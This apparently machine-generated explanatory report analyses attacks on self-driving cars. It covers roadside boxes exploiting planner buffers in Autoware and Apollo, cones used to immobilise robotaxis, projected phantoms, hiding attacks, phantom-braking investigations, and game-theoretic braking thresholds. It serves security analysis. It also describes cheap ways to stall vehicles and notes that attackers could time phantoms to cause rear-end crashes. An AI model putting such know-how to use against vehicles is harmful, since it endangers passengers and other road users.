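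According to the paper, the flaw affects single-lane roads up to 4.35 metres wide, assuming a car 1.95 metres wide. This includes most local roads and motorway lanes. Apollo is affected only in narrow lanes, because its default car is 2.11 metres wide and its buffer is only 0.4 metres on each side, so it needs a gap of 2.91 metres.

In a simulation with the complete Autoware software, the car stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. The researchers checked the code and concluded that it would never have moved off. In a short demonstration paper, they also showed a similar simulated stop at a motorway exit, where the car behind hit the stationary one.

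They then marked out a lane 3.5 metres wide in a car park, put a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it, and manually drove a Lincoln with a lidar down the lane. When they ran Autoware on the recordings, it correctly detected both objects and decided to stop in every frame. Because the planner was not controlling the car, the test did not show the car physically stopping.

The braking threshold does not affect these cases. The boxes' existence probability is correctly close to 1, and the mistake comes later, in the geometric test of whether they are in the way. A second sensor or an authenticity check would confirm that the boxes are real.

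An attacker could use a phantom instead of a box. It would not have to appear in the lane or resemble a person, because the buffer applies to any static obstacle. Wan and colleagues expect an attacker who can also deceive the sensors to find more flaws of this kind, but they note that the extra equipment makes such an attack less practical. A phantom's main advantage is that it can disappear before anyone comes to look, but it must last as long as the stop. A cardboard box costs almost nothing and keeps the car waiting after the attacker has left.

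### Why a smaller margin is not an easy fix

Wan and colleagues warn that reducing the buffer, the obvious remedy, could cause collisions, because developers may have tuned the existing values to ensure safety. A side buffer also allows for errors in an object's measured position and for a parked car's door suddenly opening. Tests that give the planner perfect information do not show these benefits.

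A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 2.7-metre lane has 35 centimetres to spare on each side. A fixed buffer must be no larger than that to guarantee that objects outside the lane never block the car. This may be enough room to pass a box at walking pace, but it is very little for passing a pedestrian at 50 km/h.

Wan and colleagues therefore suggest a buffer that varies with speed, since a slower car needs less room. The car could then creep past the boxes, so the attacker would cause a short delay instead of a blocked road. They leave the design to future work because the right buffer also depends on the vehicle and the state of the road. They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements of roadside objects.

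Wan and colleagues confirmed that all the flaws in Apollo 5.0 were still present in version 6.0, the latest at the time. Their tests cover software from 2022 and earlier, and later releases may behave differently. They had no access to robotaxi companies' private software, but they cite a passenger's video of a Waymo robotaxi that got stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that were not blocking its way. Remote staff intervened twice and made things worse. The screen inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspect a planning flaw, but they could not confirm it.

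### People who stop robotaxis openly

In July 2023 Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group in San Francisco that opposes cars, began to stop driverless taxis from Waymo and Cruise by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The group demonstrated the method in a TikTok video, according to *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023). A reporter from Mission Local (2023) followed four members one Saturday night and saw them stop three cars. On the busiest night of that week the group stopped about ten, and company staff could arrive to free a car within ten minutes. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports dozens of incidents over a few months.

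It is not clear why a cone on the bonnet stops these cars. Mission Local reported that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency, but a Waymo spokesperson said the activists misunderstood the technology. Neither company answered questions about the cause from the US public broadcaster NPR, whose report KQED carried. Whatever the cause, the cars stopped for a real object that posed no danger, and they could not resolve the situation without help.

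Other people have blocked cars with their own bodies. In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and demanded the phone number of the woman inside, KQED reported. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco stopped a Waymo with three passengers, punched its windows and threatened to kill them. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) notes that a taxi driver would have driven away. In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded a car with a passenger inside, according to SFist (2026).

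When two men attacked a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson in San Francisco on 9 May 2026, he could do little. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* reports that the car stayed still after one of the men grabbed its bumper, and that remote support declined Watson's request to move it while the men smashed the windows. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that the attack lasted about ten minutes.

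The car correctly detected a person in all these cases, and driving on might have injured someone. SFist asks whether a car should try to escape at the risk of hitting the attacker or a bystander. The same article reports that Waymo's cars have become more assertive over the years but remain very cautious near crosswalks when pedestrians are about.

Robotaxis can also get stuck without any attacker. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars got stuck in the crowds and traffic around San Francisco's fireworks. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state that they had blocked key streets and stopped traffic. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events and provided millions of rides in the city. The reports of people obstructing robotaxis are individual cases, so they do not show what share of rides people disrupt.

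Drivers take advantage of cautious vehicles too. Wan and colleagues cite reports from Waymo, Uber and Volvo that human drivers "bullied" their automated cars. Waymo's cars had trouble pulling away from stop signs because other drivers kept going first. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) describes the same behaviour towards automated minibuses in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. The minibuses ran on real commuter routes for several weeks. Once local people learned that the minibuses stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of them, and some pedestrians did it for fun.

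Protesters, harassers and people looking for amusement have all stopped automated vehicles in public, some in front of cameras or journalists. The Ben-Gurion team argued that fear of exposure had held attackers back, but it evidently did not deter these people. It may still deter someone who wants to cause a crash, for which the penalties are much heavier. Someone who only wants to hold up a robotaxi can use a traffic cone, and so has little reason to buy a projector.

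### The crosswalk game

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) summarises a game-theoretic analysis of why people would take advantage of a cautious car. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, both suffer far more than the loser would have. A pedestrian and a car at a crosswalk are in a similar position, since each gets through sooner if the other waits.

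On most streets today the pedestrian waits, even with the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. The reasoning fits into one inequality. If $q$ is the chance that the car will not stop, $H$ the cost to the pedestrian of being hit and $W$ the cost of waiting, it pays to step out when

$$q\,H < W$$

Suppose that being hit is a million times as bad as waiting. If one driver in 10,000 fails to stop, stepping out is on average 100 times as bad as waiting, so the pedestrian should wait. If an automated car fails to stop only once in ten million encounters, stepping out is on average a tenth as bad as waiting, so the pedestrian should go. A safer car is therefore in a weaker position, because pedestrians have less reason to yield to it. Millard-Ball told TransportXtra that autonomous vehicles are "fundamentally unable to win the game of chicken".

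Millard-Ball expects that pedestrians in dense city centres would cross wherever they liked, delaying cars so much that people might walk or cycle instead. Cities could respond with fences and stricter rules against jaywalking, or give more of the street to pedestrians.

The prediction depends on two conditions. First, the car must have enough distance to brake, so even a pedestrian who trusts the technology has reason not to step out right in front of it. Second, pedestrians must be able to tell that the car is automated. According to The Drive, while human-driven and automated cars share the road and look alike, people may wait because they are unsure which kind is coming. The company logo and rooftop sensors on a robotaxi remove most of that uncertainty.

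### Why a car that always yields gets nowhere

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) extended the idea to an encounter with several moves. In its model, called sequential chicken, two road users approach the same crossing point on a grid. Each turn, both choose at the same time whether to advance one square or two. A collision reduces each user's payoff by $U_{\text{crash}}$, and each turn of delay reduces it by $U_{\text{time}}$. They cannot steer or communicate, and they learn each other's intentions only from their positions.

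If $y$ and $x$ are the numbers of squares that the two still have to go, each turn is a small game whose possible results are the games that could follow it:

$$v(y,x)=\operatorname{val}\begin{pmatrix} v(y-1,\,x-1) & v(y-1,\,x-2)\\ v(y-2,\,x-1) & v(y-2,\,x-2)\end{pmatrix}$$

Here $v$ is the expected result for both players, and "val" is the result when neither could do better by changing only their own strategy. A computer can solve the game by working backwards from the crossing point.

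The solution requires both players to choose partly at random, which always leaves some chance of a collision. In a simplified game with a single turn, suppose a player loses 1 point by yielding, 1,000 points in a collision and none by going ahead while the other yields. If each player goes ahead in one of every 1,000 encounters, at random, neither can do better by changing strategy. Going ahead then loses an average of 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 point, the same as yielding, and the two collide once in a million encounters on average. If one player is a car that always yields, the other can go ahead every time without losing any points, while the car loses 1 point in every encounter.

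Camara and colleagues conclude that such a car "will make little or no progress" and that road users need a credible threat of collision to avoid exploitation. The threat can be very small when the other party is a pedestrian. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), a review of this research, reports that the optimal strategy for the side that would suffer more in a crash is to yield more often.

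The model leaves out much of what happens on a road. Neither player can stop completely, as real cars often do, and Fox and colleagues suggest that other forms of signalling could reduce the chance of a collision. Experiments have also not yet produced realistic values for how much weight players give to avoiding a crash compared with saving time. Camara and colleagues had 16 people play the model as a board game, and the values that best fitted their moves gave more weight to saving time. On a real road, avoiding a crash would matter more. The researchers think the game encouraged people to play to win, and they present the experiment only as an illustration of their method.

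The minibuses support the general prediction, at least for vehicles that people have learned to exploit. Waymo's millions of rides contradict the prediction's extreme form, because most pedestrians evidently do not block a robotaxi whenever they can. No company could openly program its cars to hit people occasionally, but Camara and colleagues suggest milder penalties, such as sounding the horn or spraying an annoying pedestrian with water.

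None of these penalties would deter someone who uses phantoms. In the crosswalk inequality, the harm $H$ from being hit is zero for a projected pedestrian, so no value of $q$ deters the attacker. The condition about braking distance also no longer applies. A real pedestrian has a strong reason to leave the car room to stop, but an attacker can make a phantom appear so close that the car has to brake as hard as it can.

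An attacker also has a different goal from a pedestrian, who wants to cross and then lets the car continue. The attacker just wants the car to stop. If the car drives on in one encounter out of 1,000, the attacker still succeeds in the other 999. A more assertive car might persuade real pedestrians to wait, at some risk to them, but it would have almost no effect on a person with a projector.

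## How much harm does each kind of error do?

Evidence on how much harm false stops and missed detections do comes from a crash investigation, thousands of complaints by car owners, and simulations.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives the fullest account. The radar on the car, a modified Volvo XC90, detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away and the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h), but the software then did not classify her correctly or predict her path.

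| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
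| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It kept treating a woman walking steadily towards the car's lane as a new object with no history, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

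At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds there was no longer room, and only hard braking was left. Uber's design treated this as an emergency, defined as a situation that needed more than 7 m/s² of deceleration or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second. Uber called this action suppression and told investigators that it was meant to keep false alarms from causing unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the software could check the hazard and the human operator could take over, although no alert told the operator to do so.

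When the second was over, 0.2 seconds remained. Another rule then applied. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually, but would not brake hard just to soften the impact. The operator had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

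NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of the one-second delay. When suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and already slowing slightly for a planned turn. If it had started braking immediately, within Uber's own limits, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 30 mph (48 km/h). Much of that speed is due to the limit on how quickly braking could build up. After the crash Uber raised that limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph (35 km/h).

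The Volvo also had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its own system active. The car would have avoided her in 17 of them, mostly by slowing enough for her to get past, and would have hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but the British testing centre Thatcham Research got a similar result on a closed course with a dummy and a standard XC90, which either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

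This was a missed detection if the term includes a failure to react, but a lower braking threshold would not have prevented it. The software had detected an object more than five seconds before the crash. The precaution against false alarms took effect after detection, and its designers could accept it because they relied on the operator to brake. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It accepted that a short suppression "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in an experimental system, but concluded that the design had removed a layer of protection.

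Uber shortened the suppression period in steps and then dropped it, and reported no increase in false alarms or needless hard braking. That is weak evidence that the precaution had been unnecessary, because by then Uber was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, while the Tempe car had been allowed to go 45 mph.

Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not give the reasons, and cars that stop correctly at traffic lights also get hit from behind, so nobody can tell in how many of these cases the test car had braked for nothing.

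### Phantom braking in Teslas

The largest public record of false braking comes from a US investigation of Tesla. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), which opened the case that February, counts 354 complaints in nine months from owners of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. The owners described sudden braking at highway speed, without warning and often several times in one drive.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 vehicles. The agency received 1,182 complaints, and Tesla had 25,731 reports of its own. Without duplicates, the total is 25,900, or about one for every 27 vehicles. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case on 29 June 2026.

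In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds, and the driver saw no vehicle ahead that could explain it. Many complaints involved fast roads in sunshine, with shadows on the surface. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes. The slowdowns happened only when adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on. NHTSA distinguishes them from automatic emergency braking, which sounds a collision warning when it acts.

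NHTSA closed the case because the hazard it could demonstrate was low. It judged that the slowdowns had not shortened the distance to the car behind by enough to cause a crash. It took no action against Tesla, but said that closing the investigation did not mean it had found the cars free of safety defects, and it may act again.

The complaint figures are a poor measure of how often the cars braked. Complaints rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage, so publicity evidently affected them. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and the agency counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates probably explain much of that fall, though some owners may have stopped reporting incidents. The absence of collisions is more informative, because a driver hit from behind would have had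 a strong reason to report it.

### Crashes in the Honda complaints

NHTSA opened an investigation into Honda five days after the Tesla investigation began. The agency's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) lists 278 complaints and six crashes among an estimated 1.7 million Accords and CR-Vs. In 2024 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the next stage of investigation. According to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*, it then covered 2.99 million vehicles, and Honda knew of 1,991 possibly related reports.

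By that time NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints, 31 alleging a crash and 50 an injury. Counting reports from Honda and other sources, false braking may have caused 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) opened a related investigation into 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports, starting from 475 reports and three alleged crashes.

Honda's explanation was that some customers may not have adequately understood the system and its limits. Many owners told the agency that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. In July 2026 the company gave a different reason for at least some of the cars. In *Product Update*, a message to Honda dealers, Blank (2026) announced new software for certain 2018–20 Accords and 2017–19 CR-Vs because "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration. The accompanying bulletin,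 American Honda's *Product Update* (2026), links the problem to the Collision Mitigation Braking System, Honda's name for its automatic emergency braking.

About 2.4% of the Honda complaints to NHTSA alleged a crash. At the same rate, 28 of the Tesla complaints would have alleged one, but the agency found none. The Honda crashes are allegations, and people who have crashed are more likely to complain, but that is true of both makes. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. A more plausible explanation, inferred from how the two functions work, is that emergency braking is meant to be hard because it responds to imminent crashes, whereas the Teslas typically slowed by a limited amount before the driver pressed the accelerator.

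### How a loss of speed becomes a crash

The danger to the car behind depends mostly on how much speed the braking car loses. Suppose that the following driver copies the braking exactly, but $\tau$ seconds late. The following car is then always where the leading car was $\tau$ seconds earlier, less a fixed distance. The gap between them therefore changes only with the distance that the leading car covers in $\tau$ seconds. That distance is $v\tau$ before the braking and $(v-\Delta v)\tau$ afterwards, where $v$ is the original speed and $\Delta v$ the speed lost. The gap shrinks by the difference:

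$$\text{distance lost} = \Delta v \times \tau$$

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a driver one second behind has a gap of 30 metres. The table assumes a delay of 1.5 seconds.

| Speed lost | Distance lost | Left of a 30 m gap | Left of a 60 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m/s (10 mph) | 7 m | 23 m | 53 m |
| 6.7 m/s (15 mph) | 10 m | 20 m | 50 m |
| 8.9 m/s (20 mph) | 13 m | 17 m | 47 m |
| 30 m/s (full stop) | 45 m | Collision | 15 m |

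Even the largest of the typical Tesla slowdowns would close less than half of a one-second gap, which fits the absence of collisions. A driver half a second behind, at 15 metres, would have had less than two metres left. In the Ben-Gurion test, a projected pedestrian slowed a Tesla from 18 to 14 mph, which would have shortened the gap to a following driver by less than three metres.

If the car in front brakes to a full stop and both cars brake equally hard, speed doesn't affect whether they collide. A driver following $h$ seconds behind has a gap of $vh$ and loses $v\tau$ of it while reacting, so the cars collide whenever $\tau$ is greater than $h$. A driver who follows one second behind and needs 1.5 seconds to react will hit the car in front at any speed.

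Harder braking makes that collision worse. While both cars are braking at a rate $a$, the following car is faster by $a\tau$. If they brake at 7 m/s² from 30 m/s with a 30-metre gap, they collide about 3.6 seconds after the first car began to brake, at a relative speed of 10.5 m/s (38 km/h). If they brake at 3 m/s², they collide after 7.4 seconds at a relative speed of 4.5 m/s (16 km/h), and the driver behind has twice as long to notice that something is wrong and brake harder.

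An alert driver may brake harder than the car in front or swerve, and a heavy vehicle may be unable to brake as hard. If the leading car brakes at 7 m/s² and a lorry behind it manages only 5 m/s², the lorry needs another 26 metres on top of the 45, so a two-second gap is too short as well. The single penalty for needless braking in the expected-cost rule averages over all these cases.

### Missed, false and misplaced objects in a simulation

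Road records cannot compare the two errors under equal conditions. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) compared them in a simulator in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*. Their simulated car had a lidar detector, a simple tracker and two rule-based controllers: an adaptive cruise control and an emergency brake. The brake acted when the time to collision (the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed) fell below 1.2 seconds. The researchers altered the list of objects that reached the controllers in ways that earlier work had shown attacks can produce, but they did not reproduce any physical attack.

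Removing a real vehicle from the list did the most harm. When the car ahead was missing for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the car as new when it reappeared, and started to brake 0.6 seconds late on average. At 30 m/s a car covers 18 metres in that time. Stop-and-go traffic had fewer collisions, but the cars came within a metre of each other in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% when the list was correct.

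Ganiuly and colleagues report that a phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. In nearly three quarters of those cases, the phantom had lasted less than 0.3 seconds. They also report that "no collisions occurred with phantom obstacles". Since a car cannot hit a phantom, it is unclear whether they mean that no following vehicle hit the braking car. They describe a serious risk of rear-end crashes because the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds straight after the false braking in 38.7% of affected runs.

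When the system placed obstacles 20% too far away, the car braked half a second late on average, and the time to collision fell below one second in 18.7% of highway runs. When it placed them too close, emergency braking became 46.2% more frequent and the average speed in stop-and-go traffic dropped by 8.1%. When detections flickered on and off between frames, the car rapidly alternated between braking and accelerating in about half of the runs.

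In this simulation, a short disappearance did more damage than a phantom, as designers of self-driving cars assume. But the percentages depend on how long and how often the researchers injected each error, so their ratio does not measure the relative harm on real roads. The controllers were also deliberately simple, and a commercial system with several sensors may behave differently. The emergency brake had a threshold of 1.2 seconds and acted in 6.1% of normal runs, even though the shortest time to collision in those runs was 1.6 seconds. The paper does not explain this discrepancy, which may be due to differences between the controller's estimates and the true values.

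### Equal detection errors, unequal consequences

Most tests of detectors count all errors equally, even though some do far more harm than others. A missed car behind the vehicle counts as much as a missed car in front of it. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) weighs a perception error by its effect on the planner's choice. Li and Yang both worked at QCraft, a self-driving company, and used the planner from its cars.

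Their planner gives every possible action a score, called its expected utility, which combines goals such as safety, comfort and progress. Let $a^*$ be the best action in the real scene and $a$ some alternative. The effect of an error is the change in the planner's preference for $a^*$:

$$\Delta = \big[EU_{\text{seen}}(a^*) - EU_{\text{seen}}(a)\big] - \big[EU_{\text{true}}(a^*) - EU_{\text{true}}(a)\big]$$

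$EU_{\text{true}}$ is the expected utility given the real scene, and $EU_{\text{seen}}$ is the expected utility given what the perception software reported. The TIP metric is the most negative value of $\Delta$ over all the alternatives.

In one of their examples, a traffic cone stands beside the path of a car. Driving on loses 10 points if the cone is in the way and none if it is not, and braking hard always loses 5. In the real scene, driving on is better by 5 points. If the software places the cone two metres too far to the right, in front of the car, driving on looks worse by 5 points, and $\Delta$ is −10. If it places the cone five metres too far to the right, on the other side of the road, the path is clear again and $\Delta$ is zero, so the larger position error does no harm.

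Distance can be a misleading guide to harm in the same way. Li and Yang tested the effect of missing a stationary vehicle in the path of a car that was travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h), would brake at no more than 4 m/s² and needed about 30 metres to stop. A miss did the most harm when the vehicle was 30 metres ahead. At 20 or 25 metres the car would have crashed even if it had detected the vehicle, so the miss made less difference. Two of the metrics they compared rated the nearest miss as the worst. TIP gave no weight to misses behind the car, whereas two metrics based on standard detection scores or distance gave them as much weight as misses in front.

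The harm from false objects varies just as much. In one recording from QCraft's cars, a single false detection made the planner brake so abruptly that the deceleration changed at 76 m/s³, when the usual limit is about 1 m/s³. An older metric, which compares only the planned paths with and without the error, gave the error a mild score.

Li and Yang tested which metric came closest to human judgement by showing ten drivers 258 pairs of scenes on which the metrics disagreed and asking which error was worse. The drivers agreed with TIP 82% of the time against a standard detection score and 61% of the time against the metric that compares paths. The panel was small, and 61% is a modest lead. The scores also depend on the planner, so an error that is harmless for one company's car may be serious for another's.

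### Why accidental rates do not predict attacks

In the Tesla record, shadows and similar accidental triggers caused false braking that was harmless largely because it was brief. A phantom that stayed in view until the car had stopped would increase the loss from 10 metres to 45.

The place and moment of a false stop matter as much as its duration. Suppose one driver in fifty on a certain road follows so closely that a false stop would cause a crash. If false stops happen at random, 2% of them end in a crash. An attacker who can see the traffic and waits for such a driver could bring that close to 100%. The average harm per false stop would then be nearly fifty times as high, even with the same cars, software and phantom. A long complaint record provides a good estimate of the 2% but can't be used to estimate the crash rate under attack.

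An attack can also make several cars brake in the same place. Accidental false braking is scattered across a country, so it rarely affects two cars close together. But cars of one model often run the same software, so a phantom that works on one is likely to work on the next. Several cars stopping at one spot could block a road or cause a pile-up, and counting separate incidents would not reveal that risk.

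Missed detections follow the same pattern. The Tempe crash happened when several unlucky things coincided: a woman was crossing at night in an unexpected place, the software kept losing track of her, and the operator was looking down. Ganiuly and colleagues point out that emergency braking and cruise control work on the assumption that perception errors are rare, brief and unrelated to one another. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary noise. But an attacker who hides a vehicle from a lidar can make the errors last, or time them for the moment when the car should start to brake. The car can then crash even if its controller follows its specification exactly.

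Reducing accidental braking errors may not protect cars against attacks either. Tesla's 2022 updates targeted the slowdowns that owners complained about, and complaints have fallen from hundreds to three. The updates may also have made the cars harder to fool on purpose, but the drop in complaints doesn't show whether they did, because shadows on a sunny road are a different input from a projected pedestrian.

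The error can also run in the other direction. Total harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the harm of each, so if nobody tries, the harm is zero however badly the cars would react. Complaint records provide neither the number of attempts nor the harm of a well-chosen one. The number of attempts depends on people's motives, and measuring the harm of a well-chosen attempt requires tests that deliberately look for the worst case.

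## How should the braking threshold be set when an attacker picks the error?

A car's braking threshold affects how many people attempt an attack and how much damage each attempt does. A low threshold makes phantom attacks more likely to work, and a high one does the same for hiding attacks, in which someone causes the system to miss a real object. The designer therefore has to predict what attackers will do once they know how the car behaves.

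### Why the expected-cost rule breaks down

With penalties of 10 for needless braking and 1,000 for a miss, a car following the expected-cost rule brakes whenever an object has more than about a 1% chance of being real. Suppose that on one road 20 of every 1,000 faint detections are people. That is 2%, so the car brakes. An attacker then creates 3,000 phantoms that look the same to the detector. Only 20 of the 4,000 detections are now people, or 0.5%, so the car drives on, although 20 people are still crossing the road.

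If the designer raises the threshold, the phantoms stop working and the attacker has no reason to continue. The proportion of real people then returns to 2%, and the car now drives on when it should brake. The rule calculates the threshold from $p$, which itself changes with the threshold.

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) describe the same problem in spam filtering, where spammers rewrite their messages to get past each new filter. They point out that standard methods for data that change over time do not solve it, because those methods do not model the change as depending on the filter. *Configuration of Detection Software*, which compares ways of tuning fraud detectors, similarly criticizes decision theory for assuming that a firm's choices do not influence the fraudsters.

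An attacker can also influence the evidence about a single object. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the spammer looks for the easiest set of changes that will get a message past the filter, and makes them only if the gain is worth the effort. A braking threshold similarly affects how much effort an attack takes. Raising it from 1% to 9.1% means that a phantom needs evidence about ten times as strong, measured in odds. That may stop a crude phantom, but one that already scores 90% triggers braking at either threshold. Yahia and colleagues raised their phantom car's score by adding mirror tiles, and they place the vulnerability at the sensor, not in the planning software.

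A carefully tuned threshold may perform badly later even if no attacker reacts to it. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested a simple program that detects computer break-ins. They chose the threshold with the lowest expected loss on two weeks of recorded activity, then applied it to three other weeks. The loss per monitored program run was about 2.4 times as high in those weeks, even though attacks were less than half as frequent. Some ordinary programs behaved differently, and more attacks got past the detector.

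### A game between designer and attacker

In a Stackelberg game, a model from game theory, one side commits first and the other responds. *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) uses such a game to set thresholds for intrusion detectors. The defender chooses the thresholds, and the attacker, who knows them, chooses the most profitable targets. The assumption that the attacker knows the thresholds rests on Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

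The same structure fits a car. The designer chooses a cautious or a strict braking threshold. The attacker observes the choice and then picks a phantom attack, a hiding attack or no attack, whichever brings the largest gain after costs. The following example uses invented numbers. The harms are the same 10 and 1,000, and the attacker gains whatever the public loses. A phantom attack costs the attacker 5, and a hiding attack costs 200.

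| | Cautious threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a phantom attack succeeds | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Expected public loss from a phantom attack | 9 | 2 |
| Attacker's gain after the cost of 5 | 4 | −3 |
| Chance that a hiding attack succeeds | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Expected public loss from a hiding attack | 100 | 600 |
| Attacker's gain after the cost of 200 | −100 | 400 |
| Attacker's best choice | Phantom | Hiding |
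| Resulting public loss | 9 | 600 |

The strict threshold removes the attacker's incentive to create phantom objects, as intended, but it gives the attacker a reason to hide real objects, which raises the expected loss from 9 to 600. The cautious threshold is still the better choice, even though a car using it stops for phantoms nine times out of ten.

In this example, the low threshold makes hiding attacks not worth attempting, so every attack on roads where cautious cars drive is a phantom attack. A designer who studied only the incident reports might conclude that the threshold was too low, because the reports would not show the hiding attacks it prevents.

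A false stop could do much more harm than 10, for instance if the attacker waits until a lorry is close behind. The cautious threshold remains better until that harm reaches about 667, two thirds of the harm of hitting a pedestrian. At that point, a phantom attack on a cautious car causes an expected loss of 0.9 × 667 ≈ 600, as much as a hiding attack on a strict one.

### If nobody can hide a pedestrian

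If the attacker cannot hide real objects, the strict threshold becomes the better choice, counting only losses from attacks. The attacker still creates phantoms against the cautious threshold, causing a loss of 9, but does nothing against the strict one.

It also misses more real pedestrians by accident, though, and avoids some accidental false stops. Let $a$ be the average number of opportunities for an attack per trip, $f$ the number of accidental false stops per trip that the strict threshold avoids, and $m$ the number of additional pedestrians per trip that the car hits because of it. The strict threshold is better when

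$$9a + 10f > 1000m$$

If an attacker is waiting on one trip in 1,000 and there are no accidental false stops to avoid, the left side is 0.009. The strict threshold is then better only if it causes fewer than nine additional pedestrian collisions per million trips. If it also prevents an accidental false stop on one trip in 100, the limit rises to 109 per million. Attacks account for nine of those 109, so at this frequency accidental false stops largely determine the threshold. Attacks would matter as much as accidental false stops only if the two were about equally common.

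If hiding attacks are possible after all, the strict threshold also loses 600 each time an attacker has an opportunity. If an attacker is present on one trip in 1,000, this adds 0.6 to the right side, more than five times the total benefit of 0.109. The designer's choice therefore depends much more on whether hiding attacks are feasible than on how well phantoms work.

### A limit on one error

A designer who doesn't want to put a number on the harm of a collision can set a limit on one type of error and then reduce the other as far as possible. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. Taylor and colleagues used a rule of this kind when they set their camera detector to miss no more than a fifth of objects.

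The choice of which error to limit can determine which threshold the designer can use. In the example, a 20% limit on successful hiding attacks rules out the strict threshold, while the same limit on successful phantom attacks rules out the cautious one. Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, use the common version, which limits false alarms. They note that the designer should limit misses instead where a miss is more serious. For a driverless car, that means first setting a limit on missed pedestrians and then accepting the resulting false stops.

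A limit that holds in ordinary traffic may fail under attack. Hu and colleagues model an attacker who alters the evidence before it reaches the detector and pays more the further the altered evidence departs from the original. If the detector takes the evidence at face value, their equations imply that its detection rate falls from $P$ to

$$P' = \frac{P\,e^{-1/k}}{1-P+P\,e^{-1/k}}$$

where $k$ is the price of altering the evidence, relative to the benefit of escaping detection. Applied to a hiding attack on a car that normally detects 90% of pedestrians, the formula gives a detection rate of 77% when $k$ is 1, 55% when it is 0.5 and 6% when it is 0.2. A detector that expects the attacker does better, because it can allow for the way the attacker is likely to distort the evidence. It still does worse than a detector that nobody is attacking.

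In *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018), the attacker can cause both errors, and the defender's limit on false positives has to hold under the worst permitted attack. The paper also shows when no decision rule can work well. Suppose a detector reports a person in 80% of frames when one is there and in 30% of frames when there is only a bush. With enough frames, the two are easy to tell apart. But an attacker who can change a quarter of the frames can bring both rates to 55%, and then more frames do not help.

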